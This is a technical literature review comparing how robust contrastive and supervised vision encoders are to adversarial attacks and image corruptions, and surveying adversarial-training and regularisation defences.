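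DINOv2 held up better in a study of detectors for AI-generated images. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that attacks on a detector built on frozen DINOv2 succeeded at most 62 percent of the time, less often than attacks on detectors built on CLIP or Swin, another vision transformer. The paper's explanation is that DINOv2 was trained on both whole images and small patches. But the encoders also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show that this is the cause.

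Evidence on the effect of size is mixed. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence for models that spot product defects and found that the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders worked best under attack. But on ImageNet, Çağatan and colleagues found an overall drop of 57 percent for the smallest DINOv2 and 48 percent for the next size up. *DINOv3* (2025) reports strong results for the family's newest encoder on images with random corruptions, but these are weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

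### The loss compared with the rest of the design

If the contrastive loss determined robustness, encoders that share it should be similarly robust. SimCLR and all three versions of MoCo use the same contrastive loss, InfoNCE, so Çağatan and colleagues compared the MoCo versions on ImageNet. They also tested MoCoV3 early in its training, after 100 passes through the data. The figures are in percent.

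| Encoder | Standard accuracy | Per-image drop | Universal drop | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV1 | 60.6 | 66 | 77 | 71 |
| MoCoV2 | 67.7 | 64 | 39 | 52 |
| MoCoV3, 100 passes | 68.9 | 56 | 40 | 48 |
| MoCoV3, 1,000 passes | 74.6 | 54 | 36 | 46 |

The overall drops for MoCo range from 46 to 71 percent, a wider spread than the 46 to 57 percent among the eight main encoders. Other design choices can evidently matter more than whether the loss is InfoNCE.

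MoCoV2 added a multi-layer projection head and stronger image alterations, and almost all of the resulting gain in robustness was against universal perturbations. MoCoV3 removed the queue of stored negatives, used larger batches and added a prediction head, a small extra network like the one in BYOL. Its gain was mostly against per-image attacks. Longer training or higher accuracy can't explain this gain, since MoCoV3 already had most of it after 100 passes through the training data, when its standard accuracy was only about one point above MoCoV2's.

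Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the two heads and the slowly updated copy of the encoder, which MoCoV3 and BYOL share. The heads are plausible causes, but each new version changed several things at once. The slowly updated copy is a less convincing cause, because MoCoV1 also had one and was the least robust encoder in the comparison. DINO has one too, and its ResNet lost more under per-image attacks than any other main encoder.

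The image alterations used in pretraining probably matter as well. BYOL's overall drop was 55 percent without colour changes and 54 percent with only crops and colour changes. Three versions with the full set of alterations lost 48 to 50 percent, despite different batch sizes. Changing only the alterations can therefore move the overall drop by about five points, several times the gap between SimCLR and the supervised encoder. Self-supervised encoders also usually train for longer than supervised ones. Because these other factors vary too, the small differences in the main ImageNet comparison can't be attributed to the presence or absence of labels.

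The type of network had an even larger effect, but in opposite directions for DINO and MoCoV3. DINO's overall drop was 55 percent with a ResNet-50, 46 percent with a vision transformer of similar size and 42 percent with a transformer that had about four times as many parameters. MoCoV3's drops with the same three networks were 46, 61 and 51 percent.

Part of this comparison is unreliable because Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt some of the universal attacks from convolutional networks to transformers. One of these adapted attacks barely lowered any transformer's accuracy. Another universal attack reduced every transformer to 0.1 percent accuracy, equivalent to guessing among a thousand classes, but left the two ResNets above 67 percent. Per-image attacks show a smaller contrast in the same direction. DINO's drop was 64 percent as a ResNet and 51 and 45 percent as a transformer, while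 MoCoV3's was 54 percent as a ResNet and 58 and 54 percent as a transformer.

### Why the results differ from those of Gupta and colleagues

Çağatan and colleagues present their results as contradicting Gupta and colleagues, who found contrastive encoders weaker, but the two groups' FGSM measurements nearly match. At a perturbation size of 0.25/255, both groups report accuracies of 46.69 percent for the larger MoCoV3 transformer and 58.36 percent for the larger DINO transformer.

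The conflict comes partly from the choice of MoCoV3 encoder. Gupta and colleagues tested only the transformer version, which performs poorly, while the benchmark's main comparison used the ResNet version, which was the most robust of all. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, MoCoV3 lost 39 percent of its accuracy under FGSM at 0.25/255, compared with 24 percent for a supervised transformer. Çağatan and colleagues had no supervised transformer, so they couldn't test whether MoCoV3's weakness relative to supervised training persists under their wider set of attacks.

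The strength of PGD also differed. Both groups ran 40 steps at 0.25/255 on the same kinds of published ResNet, with these results in percent:

| Encoder | Accuracy, Gupta and colleagues | Drop | Accuracy, Çağatan and colleagues | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.2 | 63 | 35.4 | 54 |
| BYOL | 32.6 | 56 | 39.8 | 47 |
| SwAV | 11.7 | 84 | 26.7 | 64 |
| SimCLR | 10.9 | 84 | 26.8 | 61 |

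The gap between SimCLR and the supervised encoder was 21 points in the earlier study but only 7 in Çağatan and colleagues' later one, where a weaker attack hid most of it. Their PGD seems to have been poorly tuned, since all eight encoders were slightly more accurate after 40 steps than after 20. Results from AutoAttack, which adjusts its own step size, support the larger gap. In Gupta and colleagues' tests at 0.25/255, AutoAttack removed 94 percent of SimCLR's accuracy and 79 percent of the supervised encoder's.

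Under per-image attacks, SimCLR had a larger relative drop in accuracy than the supervised encoder in both studies. The later study's average also included 16 universal perturbations, which Gupta and colleagues did not use. Under those, SimCLR had the smaller relative drop because its standard accuracy was lower, and this put it slightly ahead in the overall average. If the studies had compared accuracy under attack instead of relative drop, the supervised encoder would have beaten SimCLR in both.

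The results of the two studies therefore agree for SimCLR under ordinary per-image attacks. In the benchmark, the ResNet version of MoCoV3 is a clear counterexample to the broader claim that encoders trained with negative pairs are always more fragile than supervised ones. The benchmark doesn't refute Gupta and colleagues' controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, which is better evidence about the effect of the training objective, but it is more useful for choosing among published encoders.

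## Random corruption compared with deliberate attack

Some of the evidence for and against contrastive encoders comes from tests that involve no attacker. Researchers blur the images, add noise or shift the colours, and count how many the classifier still gets right. These tests are easy to run and cover problems real cameras have. But nobody chooses the blur or noise to fool a particular model, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would fare under attack. Contrastive encoders do well in some of these tests and badly in others. The results depend largely on whether the researchers corrupted the pretraining images or only the images used later, and on whether pretraining had included similar changes.

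### Why corruption tests cannot replace attacks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It consists of ImageNet's validation images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as

E over corruptions c of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

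where f is the classifier and y the correct label. This is an average, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the budget.

A model can do well against random corruption and badly against deliberate attack, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, still made a network much more stable under common perturbations. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five adversarially trained networks and found that stronger adversarial training made them worse at recognising randomly degraded images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees halved the networks' accuracy.

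### Clean pretraining and corrupted test images

The main result in favour of contrastive encoders comes from Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* They say they are not studying adversarial robustness, because their corruptions damage a whole dataset in the same way, whereas an attack makes a faint change to a single image.

They took public ResNet-50 encoders that had learned from ordinary ImageNet images and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and collections of cars and aircraft. There were two kinds of corruption:

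- Gamma distortion replaces each pixel value x with 255 · (x/255)^γ. A mid-grey value of 128 becomes 222 with γ = 0.2 and 8 with γ = 5.
- Patch shuffling cuts each image into squares. Global shuffling rearranges the squares, and local shuffling scrambles the pixels inside each one. Every image gets the same rearrangement.

Zhong and colleagues classified each image by a weighted vote among the labelled images with the nearest representations. These are the relative drops in accuracy, averaged over six corruption settings and five datasets. Where a row has two figures, they are for two versions of the encoder.

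| Encoder | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.8, 40.7 |
| SimCLR, second version | 36.5 |
| DeepCluster | 36.0 |
| BYOL | 35.6 |
| MoCoV2 | 32.8, 35.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 34.7 |
| SimSiam | 34.4 |
| SwAV | 33.9, 34.5 |

Every self-supervised encoder lost less accuracy than both supervised ones, and all but Barlow Twins still did after fine-tuning. Vision transformers showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the two supervised transformers lost 32.3 and 25.0 percent, compared with 22.9 for MoCoV3 and 20.9 for DINO. The supervised transformers differed more from each other than the better one did from either self-supervised model, so something other than labels matters at least as much.

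SimCLR's advantage in the table comes entirely from the cars and aircraft, where its standard accuracy was about 9 points lower than the supervised encoder's. The supervised encoder still recognised more of the corrupted cars (13.1 percent on average, compared with 10.1) and more of the corrupted aircraft (24.2 compared with 21.4). On the other three datasets the two encoders had almost identical average drops, but they were vulnerable to different corruptions:

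| Corruption | Supervised drop (%) | SimCLR drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, γ = 0.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 5 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Global shuffling, 16 squares | 29.4 | 34.6 |
| Global shuffling, 4-pixel squares | 53.6 | 57.2 |
| Local shuffling, 16 squares | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Local shuffling, 4-pixel squares | 42.8 | 39.8 |

SimCLR did better under gamma distortion, which resembles the brightness and contrast changes in its pretraining. It did worse when parts of the image moved around, a change its pretraining does not include. The last row may also fit this pattern, because scrambling pixels within tiny squares removes fine detail much as blur does, and SimCLR trains on blurred images.

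Gupta and colleagues got a less favourable result for SimCLR on ImageNet-C. They used only the mildest severity, to measure the models' sensitivity to small changes. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, SimCLR's drop in accuracy was 33 percent larger than the supervised model's, and SwAV's was 12 percent larger. For example, if the supervised model lost 12 percent of its accuracy, SimCLR lost about 16 percent. The exceptions were brightness and contrast, which SimCLR's augmentations include.

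Both groups used encoders pretrained on clean data, so the disagreement must come from something else, probably the classifier. Gupta and colleagues trained their classifiers on clean images, so a corruption that moved the representation could easily cause an error. Zhong and colleagues describe corrupting each dataset as a whole, although the caption of their main table mentions only the test images. If the labelled neighbours were corrupted in the same way, an encoder could move every representation a long way without losing accuracy, provided that cars stayed near similar cars. Barlow Twins' accuracy on aircraft rose from 39.2 to 43.1 percent with γ = 0.2, which suggests that the neighbours were corrupted too. If so, Zhong and colleagues' test measures how much useful information survives a corruption. Gupta and colleagues' test is closer to the Lipschitz argument, which is about how far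 the representation moves.

### Within-class spread as a help and a weakness

Zhong and colleagues suggest that contrastive encoders did better because they leave images of the same class further apart. Supervised training compresses each class and may discard features not needed to name it. A contrastive encoder may keep those features, which could still identify the object after a corruption has destroyed the more obvious ones.

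They measured spread, for representations scaled to length 1, as

U = −log E[ exp(−2 · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²) ]

where x and x′ are two random images. U is 0 if all representations coincide and 4 if every pair is perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, MoCoV2 ended up between 2.5 and 3, while supervised and SupCon encoders stayed between 1.25 and 2.2. Within single classes, spread grew during MoCoV2's training and shrank during supervised training.

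To test the explanation, Zhong and colleagues trained supervised networks with a small reward or penalty for spread. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Unaltered | Gamma, γ = 5 | Local shuffling | Global shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for spread | 94.6 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Neither | 94.2 | 72.9 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| Reward for spread | 94.2 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 |

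More spread helped against all three corruptions without reducing standard accuracy. Yet Gupta and colleagues blame spread for adversarial fragility, arguing that it leaves images close to decision boundaries. The two could both be right, because heavy corruption destroys some of the evidence in an image, which makes spare features valuable. A small attack leaves nearly all the evidence in place and pushes the representation towards the nearest boundary, so distance from that boundary matters more. Attacking these three networks would test this directly, but Zhong and colleagues did not do so.

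### Corruption during pretraining

The order reversed when Zhong and colleagues corrupted the pretraining images as well. On CIFAR-10, with the same corruption in pretraining and testing, the supervised encoder lost 16.7 percent of its accuracy on average, while MoCoV2 lost 20.3, BYOL 21.1, Barlow Twins 21.7 and DINO 25.2. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCoV2 lost 28.0 percent. The paper's text gives the supervised encoder's loss on that subset as 6.65 percent, but the eight drops in the paper's table average 11.0. The supervised encoder also lost less accuracy than MoCoV2 when the CIFAR-10 pretraining images were corrupted and the test images were clean, by an average of 33.5 percent compared with 38.4.

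Much of the damage from shuffling came from its interaction with cropping. A crop of a shuffled photograph shows an arbitrary mixture of pieces rather than the plausible part of a scene that an ordinary crop shows. When Zhong and colleagues cropped first and shuffled afterwards, MoCoV2's average accuracy over four kinds of shuffling rose from 63.7 to 77.6 percent, compared with 82.6 percent without shuffling. Its relative drop was then about the same as a supervised encoder's.

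In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also corrupted the training images, and gave SimCLR and a supervised network the same augmentations. SimCLR's accuracy fell faster than the supervised network's as the corruption of CIFAR-10 became more severe. With fog and frost, it could fall from about 80 to 40 percent, while the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable.

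Their explanation is that an encoder without labels cannot tell which features are irrelevant. Each image had its own fixed corruption, so both altered copies of a foggy photograph contained the same fog, and the fog helped to match them. Van Assel and colleagues worked this out exactly for linear encoders, which keep the features with the highest value of

variance between images / (variance between images + variance from augmentations)

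Suppose an encoder can keep only one feature, and it keeps the one with the higher ratio of between-image variance to total variance. The object has a between-image variance of 4, the fog has 9, and the augmentations add a variance of 1 to each. The ratio is 4/5 = 0.8 for the object and 9/10 = 0.9 for the fog, so the encoder keeps the fog, even if it is trained on more images. If the augmentations also add random fog with a variance of 9, the fog's ratio falls to 9/19 ≈ 0.47, and the encoder keeps the object. A supervised model with enough data learns to ignore the fog without this extra augmentation, because fog does not predict the class labels.

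Experiments with deep networks mostly agreed. When training and test images both had fog at the second-highest severity, adding fog to SimCLR's augmentations raised accuracy from 49.0 to 67.1 percent. Adding the matching corruption helped in 54 of the 80 combinations of corruption and severity. Brightness was one of two corruptions for which it did not help, perhaps because SimCLR's standard augmentations already vary brightness.

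The location of the corruption therefore explains much of the apparent conflict:

| Comparison | Pretraining images | Test images | Larger drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, first test | Clean | Corrupted, probably with corrupted labelled images | Supervised |
| Gupta and colleagues, ImageNet-C | Clean | Corrupted | SimCLR and SwAV |
| Zhong and colleagues, second test | Corrupted | Corrupted or clean | Contrastive |
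| Van Assel and colleagues | Corrupted | Not specified for the main comparison | SimCLR |

Only the two comparisons with clean pretraining are relevant to the claim of natural robustness, because that claim is about encoders tested on altered images after ordinary pretraining. The other two comparisons mainly show how much contrastive learning depends on suitable augmentations.

### Which changes an encoder learns to ignore

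A contrastive encoder's tolerance of image distortions could come from its loss or from the augmentations used in training. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight contrastive models with 24 supervised ones on 12 kinds of distortion. Only the three SimCLR models stood out, with much better results on uniform noise, low contrast and images stripped of their coarse structure. In their 2021 paper, Geirhos and colleagues found the same improvements in supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations, so the gains came from the augmentations rather than the contrastive loss.

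This finding adds to the doubt about the RUSH comparison, where the supervised encoder may have tolerated noise poorly because of milder augmentations.

SimCLR's standard augmentations do not include uniform noise, so an augmentation can help against a corruption without being identical to it. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained supervised networks with 512 combinations of nine common alterations and measured how close each combination came to each corruption in its effect on a network's features. For 12 of 15 corruptions, closer augmentations went with lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). For instance, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur and helped against it. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on new corruptions that Mintun and colleagues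 chose to be dissimilar to the usual ones.

So the invariance that contrastive pretraining produces seems to hold mainly for changes that resemble the augmentations, though the match is imperfect. SimCLR trains on blurred images and four of ImageNet-C's corruptions are blurs, yet Gupta and colleagues' only exceptions were brightness and contrast. Even for colour, the advantage may not be general, because *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning* (2021) proposes that supervised representations focus more on the object and so should be less affected by shifts in colour and contrast.

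Adversarial perturbations resemble the training augmentations much less than any of these corruptions do, because random crops, colour changes and blur don't train the encoder to ignore faint patterns computed from its own gradients.

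## Adding explicit smoothness penalties or adversarial training

Researchers have tried to make contrastive encoders smoother by adding a loss term that penalises steepness or by training them to resist attacks on the training images. The penalties have brought either small gains in robustness or gains that nobody tested with an attack. Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 40 percent or higher. The increase would have been small if standard contrastive pretraining already made encoders smooth in the directions that attackers use.

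### Penalties on steepness

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, argued that a contrastive loss can encourage steepness. A single difference is enough to tell two images apart, and a powerful network can magnify that difference without limit. The loss then does little to make the network represent anything else.

Their remedy restricts the critic, the function f(x, y) that scores how well two images match. In SimCLR, the encoder, the projection head and the cosine together play this role. The training objective is the usual contrastive one, but only 1-Lipschitz critics are allowed:

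maximise E[ f(x, y) ] − E[ log Σⱼ exp f(x, yⱼ) ] over 1-Lipschitz f

where y is the true partner of x and the yⱼ are the candidates. To enforce the limit approximately, Ozair and colleagues used a gradient penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues had devised in 2017 for image generators. In its original form it is

λ · E[ (‖∇f‖ − 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength and the average runs over sampled inputs. The penalty therefore controls the slope only at those inputs, and it discourages slopes below 1 as well as above.

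The experiments measured how much of an image the representation captures. Each image contained several handwritten characters, and its partner contained the next letter of each alphabet. With 50,000 training samples, the ordinary loss gave almost perfect accuracy for one or two characters but much lower accuracy for three, which have 137,280 possible combinations. With the penalty, accuracy was always higher and fell more gradually. On photographs of faces cut in half, the penalty raised a convolutional encoder's score for predicting facial attributes from 0.82 to 0.87.

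If the ordinary critic had already been 1-Lipschitz, the constraint should have made little difference. But Ozair and colleagues did not attack any of these models, so the gains are not evidence of robustness. The constraint also applies to the critic as a whole, so the encoder can still be steep if a later layer shrinks its outputs.

The penalty in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* acts on a different slope. Let α stand for the four settings of the colour distortion, and let F(α) be the normalised representation of the distorted image, projected onto a random direction. The penalty is

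λ · E[ ( ∇F(α) · (α′ − α) )² ]

where α′ is a second random draw of the settings. It estimates how far the representation would move if the settings changed from α to α′. The gradient is taken with respect to the four settings, not the 3,072 pixel values.

One test of this penalty showed that standard SimCLR is not fully invariant even to the alterations it uses in training. A linear regression predicted the colour settings from SimCLR's representation with an error of 0.0353, compared with 0.0408 for always guessing the average, so the representation still linearly encoded about 13 percent of the variance in the settings. With the penalty, the error was 0.0415, no better than guessing. The penalty also raised MoCoV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.9 to 58.9 percent and helped SimCLR encoders cope with stronger colour distortions than they had seen in training. The robustness tests did not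 include adversarial attacks.

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, aimed directly at attacks. They started from a local version of the margin guarantee, in which the shortest successful attack is at least r divided by the largest stretch of the Jacobian near the image. The distance r depends on a classifier that doesn't exist yet during pretraining, so they tried to reduce the stretch. Computing it exactly is too expensive, and they simplified it in three steps:

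1. They used the Jacobian at the image itself instead of searching the region around it.
2. They replaced its largest singular value with an upper bound, the product of the layers' largest singular values.
3. They penalised the sum of the squares of those values instead of their product.

The result is

(γ/2) · Σ σ_max(Wₗ)², summed over all layers up to the representation

where γ sets the strength, Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l and σ_max is its largest singular value. An earlier spectral penalty also covered the final classifier, which users of a pretrained encoder replace anyway.

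This controls the product of the singular values only loosely. If their squares average s over n layers, the product can be as large as s^(n/2). With 17 layers and s = 1.5, that is about 31.

Yang and colleagues measured robustness as the ℓ2 size of the smallest image change that fooled the model, as found by an attack that uses only the model's answers. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with Barlow Twins, the penalty slightly improved both accuracy and the average size of this change, mainly by protecting the most vulnerable images. It worked much better for a supervised ResNet-50. Applying it during pretraining on ImageNet substantially increased the change needed to fool the model after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, while accuracy stayed at about 96 percent. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning typically reduced robustness.

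Barlow Twins may have gained little because its encoder was already smooth, or because the penalty was too weak to change much. The two experiments also differ in network size and pretraining data, so they do not isolate the effect of labels. Yang and colleagues treat the limited gain as a weakness of the method and suggest trying larger datasets.

### Attacking the contrastive loss during pretraining

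In 2020, two groups adapted adversarial training to SimCLR. Kim, Tack and Hwang called their method RoCL, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues called theirs ACL. Neither needs labels, because the attack targets the contrastive loss. A training step works roughly as follows:

1. The program makes two altered copies of each image, as in SimCLR.
2. PGD changes a copy, within the perturbation budget, to raise the contrastive loss. This pushes its representation away from its partner's and towards those of other images.
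3. The encoder then learns to treat the attacked copy as a positive.

In its simplest form, the objective is

minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss( t₁(x) + δ, t₂(x) ) ]

SimCLR averages the loss over random alterations, whereas the inner maximization searches for the most damaging pixel change near each copy. The encoder can lower the loss only by responding less in the directions that PGD finds.

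RoCL adds the attacked copy to the ordinary positive pair. ACL attacks both copies and adds a separate loss for the unattacked ones:

loss( t₁(x), t₂(x) ) + loss( t₁(x) + δ₁, t₂(x) + δ₂ )

It also gives attacked and unattacked images separate batch-normalisation layers, since the two kinds of image produce different statistics inside the network.

Adding adversarial training to contrastive pretraining makes encoders much more robust. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, SimCLR had 0.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while RoCL and ACL, both of which use adversarial training, had 40.8 and 39.8 percent. Their standard accuracy was about 86 percent, compared with 92.7 percent for SimCLR.

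Ghofrani and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images, to compare each layer's representations of clean and attacked images. Adversarial training made these representations much more similar in contrastive, SupCon and supervised networks. Robustness improved most when the similarity increased near the end of the network. Without adversarial training, the contrastive encoders were the least robust of the three under PGD on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in line with Gupta and colleagues' controlled comparison.

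The benefit extends beyond SimCLR to MoCoV2. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska used their label-free attacks to adversarially train MoCoV2, its certified accuracy roughly tripled and the impersonation attack succeeded about half as often.

Robustness gained in pretraining can fade when a user trains a classifier on top. Fan, Liu and colleagues designed AdvCL (2021) to preserve it. AdvCL adds a view that keeps only an image's fine detail, and it clusters the images to provide provisional labels. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, and Fang, He and colleagues, in *3SAT*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2025, both tested AdvCL and RoCL on CIFAR-10. Both groups used ResNet-18 and linear probes trained on unattacked images, yet their accuracies differ considerably:

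| Method | Standard, Tran and colleagues | AutoAttack, Tran and colleagues | Standard, Fang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.4 | 34.2 | 77.9 | 26.1 |
| AdvCL | 86.5 | 39.8 | 73.2 | 37.5 |

Both comparisons favour AdvCL under attack, but AdvCL raises standard accuracy in one and lowers it in the other. Gupta and colleagues' 40.8 percent for RoCL is higher than either figure here. Training details evidently matter a lot, so a gap of a few points between methods in different papers is little evidence that one method is better.

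### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work found that SimCLR's strong image alterations hinder adversarial training. DynACL (2023) starts with strong alterations and gradually weakens them. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, it reached 45.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with a frozen encoder, compared with 37.6 percent for ACL.

Fang and colleagues separated the two jobs completely. Their method, 3SAT, uses altered copies only for an ordinary BYOL loss. For the adversarial part, it matches the original image x with an attacked version of itself:

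BYOL loss( t₁(x), t₂(x) ) + s · ‖ f(x) − f(x + δ) ‖²

This is slightly simplified, since BYOL compares normalised outputs from two versions of the network. The weight s rises gradually during training, because training collapses if the second term is at full strength from the start. The inputs x and x + δ are nearly identical, so an untrained encoder can match them trivially. The method computes one attack per image instead of two and took 14.3 hours on a single graphics card, about half as long as DynACL.

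These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under the two most informative tests, in percent:

| Method | Frozen encoder, standard | Frozen encoder, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.3 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 49.5 |
| DynACL | 77.4 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 50.5 |
| 3SAT | 89.1 | 49.7 | 93.6 | 66.8 |

Fine-tuning here means further adversarial training of the whole network with labels. The best supervised ResNet-18 in the comparison had 84.6 percent standard and 55.5 percent robust accuracy. 3SAT overtakes it only after fine-tuning, so labels still contribute much of the robustness. Few labels are needed, however, since 3SAT reached 52.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with 1 percent of them. Ghofrani and colleagues also found that adversarial fine-tuning helps contrastive encoders much more than SupCon or supervised encoders, probably because SupCon and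 supervised training have already used the labels.

The jump from about 50 to 66.8 percent is large for a network of the same size, so attacks designed specifically for 3SAT would be a useful check. BYOL has no negative pairs, so 3SAT's success is not evidence for a contrastive loss in particular. It does support the idea that tolerance of large alterations and tolerance of tiny pixel changes are different properties that an encoder has to learn from different pairs.

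*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, February 2026) presents a defence against an attacker who has a public pretrained encoder but doesn't know what task it will serve. The method, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that were pretrained by different methods and are then adversarially fine-tuned. The third is trained only on the user's own unattacked images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD weights the classifiers' answers by confidence, on the theory that a network is more confident about images like those it was trained on.

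Earlier defences of this kind lowered standard accuracy. One raised robust accuracy from 35.6 to 62.3 percent but reduced standard accuracy from 82.0 to 68.7 percent. ZePAD mostly avoids this loss. Across encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with 11 different methods, average standard accuracy rose from 93.3 to 93.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2 to 94.5 percent on traffic signs. For the SupCon encoder, however, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.2 to 92.4 percent. Lei and colleagues report that robust accuracy rose by more than 73 points in the best case.

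Much of the gain on traffic signs probably comes from the third encoder, which was trained on data that included traffic signs. The robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. An attack computed on one public encoder has to transfer to a different combination of networks, so it is easier to resist than an attack computed on the whole system. ZePAD is a practical defense against a realistic threat, but its results are only weak evidence about how smooth contrastive pretraining makes an encoder.

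### What the ordinary loss contributes in theory

Tran and colleagues worked out how the contrastive loss on unattacked images relates to a classifier's later robustness. Their main bound has the form

adversarial loss ≤ √( contrastive loss + A ) · ( 1 + √D )

The adversarial loss on the left is the average of the square root of the cross-entropy on attacked images, for the best linear classifier on top of the encoder. A depends on the number of negatives and their weight in the loss. D is the largest divergence an attacker can create between the distributions of attacked and clean representations, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same.

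The ordinary contrastive loss appears in the bound, so reducing it lowers the bound if D stays fixed, but D multiplies its effect. Suppose the first square root is 0.5. The adversarial loss is then at most 0.5 when D = 0 and at most 5.5 when D = 100. In the second case, halving the quantity under the first root still leaves the bound at about 3.9. If attacks push representations to places where clean ones never occur, D can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing. We should expect this with a fragile encoder, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the ordinary loss is enough alone.

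The bound also assumes that positives are independently drawn images of the same class, which is true of SupCon but not of SimCLR. D compares whole distributions rather than individual images, so an attack that swapped the representations of all the cats with those of all the dogs could leave the overall distribution unchanged while making every prediction wrong. A second bound therefore includes a contrastive loss on attacked positives, which keeps each attacked image close to its own class.

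Tran and colleagues built a training method from these terms. It combines contrastive losses on clean and attacked images with a small network that learns to distinguish clean from attacked representations. The encoder learns to fool this network. The method also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, so it encourages smoothness with respect to the weights rather than the image.

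On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the full method reached 85.1 percent standard accuracy and 38.6 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 76.4 and 34.2 for RoCL. Most of the gain remained when only the clean and attacked contrastive losses were used. That version reached 84.4 percent standard accuracy and 40.9 percent under PGD, compared with 41.7 under PGD for the full method and 38.5 for RoCL. Tran and colleagues also found that giving the clean loss more weight improved both standard and robust accuracy, whereas in supervised adversarial training, extra weight on clean images often reduces robustness. The ordinary contrastive loss can therefore help an encoder become robust, but these experiments always combined it with an adversarial loss.

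### Robustness without a small Lipschitz constant

A classifier might also avoid errors when its encoder is steep. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a tiny change to the image can move the representation any distance, but only along random directions that the attacker cannot choose. The paper is an earlier version of *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*.

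They first prove that any classifier that must always answer has at least one class for which an attacker succeeds with a probability of nearly one half, even using a single random direction. In a huge ball around the data, at least one class fills no more than half of the volume. A long enough move in a random direction therefore takes an image of that class into another class's region about half the time or more.

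The outcome changes if the classifier may answer "don't know". Balcan and colleagues' classifier finds the nearest training representation, gives its label if it is within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause an error, the attacker must now land within τ of a training image from the wrong class. With m training images, n dimensions, k random directions and a distance r to the nearest image of another class, the probability of an error is at most

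m · ( cτ / ( r · √(1 − k/n) ) )^(n − k)

where c is a constant. The exponent makes this tiny in high dimensions. If the fraction in brackets is 0.9, then with 50,000 images, 512 dimensions and one direction, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the fraction exceeds 1, the bound is useless.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 512-dimensional representations from SimCLR and SupCon, one random direction and τ = 3. For the last two rows of the table, they also deleted every training image within a distance of 3 of another class. The figures are percentages of all test images.

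| Classifier | Encoder | Wrong, no attack | Wrong, attacked | "Don't know", no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | SimCLR | 8.9 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Linear probe | SupCon | 5.6 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Abstaining | SimCLR | 15.4 | 40.7 | 2.2 |
| Abstaining | SupCon | 5.7 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Abstaining, images deleted | SimCLR | 1.1 | 1.2 | 33.4 |
| Abstaining, images deleted | SupCon | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.6 |

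Without deletion, the errors are far above the theoretical bound because real classes overlap, which makes r very small for some images. Deleting the borderline images nearly eliminates errors, but the SimCLR version then leaves a third of ordinary images unclassified, three times as many as the SupCon version. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that SimCLR separates the classes less well.

A low error rate here is also a weaker result than high robust accuracy, because answering "don't know" doesn't count as an error even though it isn't useful. An attacker who can move a representation any distance can always force that answer by moving the representation away from all the training images.

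The assumption of random directions is even more doubtful. The experiment moved the representations directly instead of changing pixels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's targeted attacks did change pixels, and could steer a representation towards a chosen image. An attacker with that control could aim for a training image of the wrong class, and abstaining would then offer much less protection.
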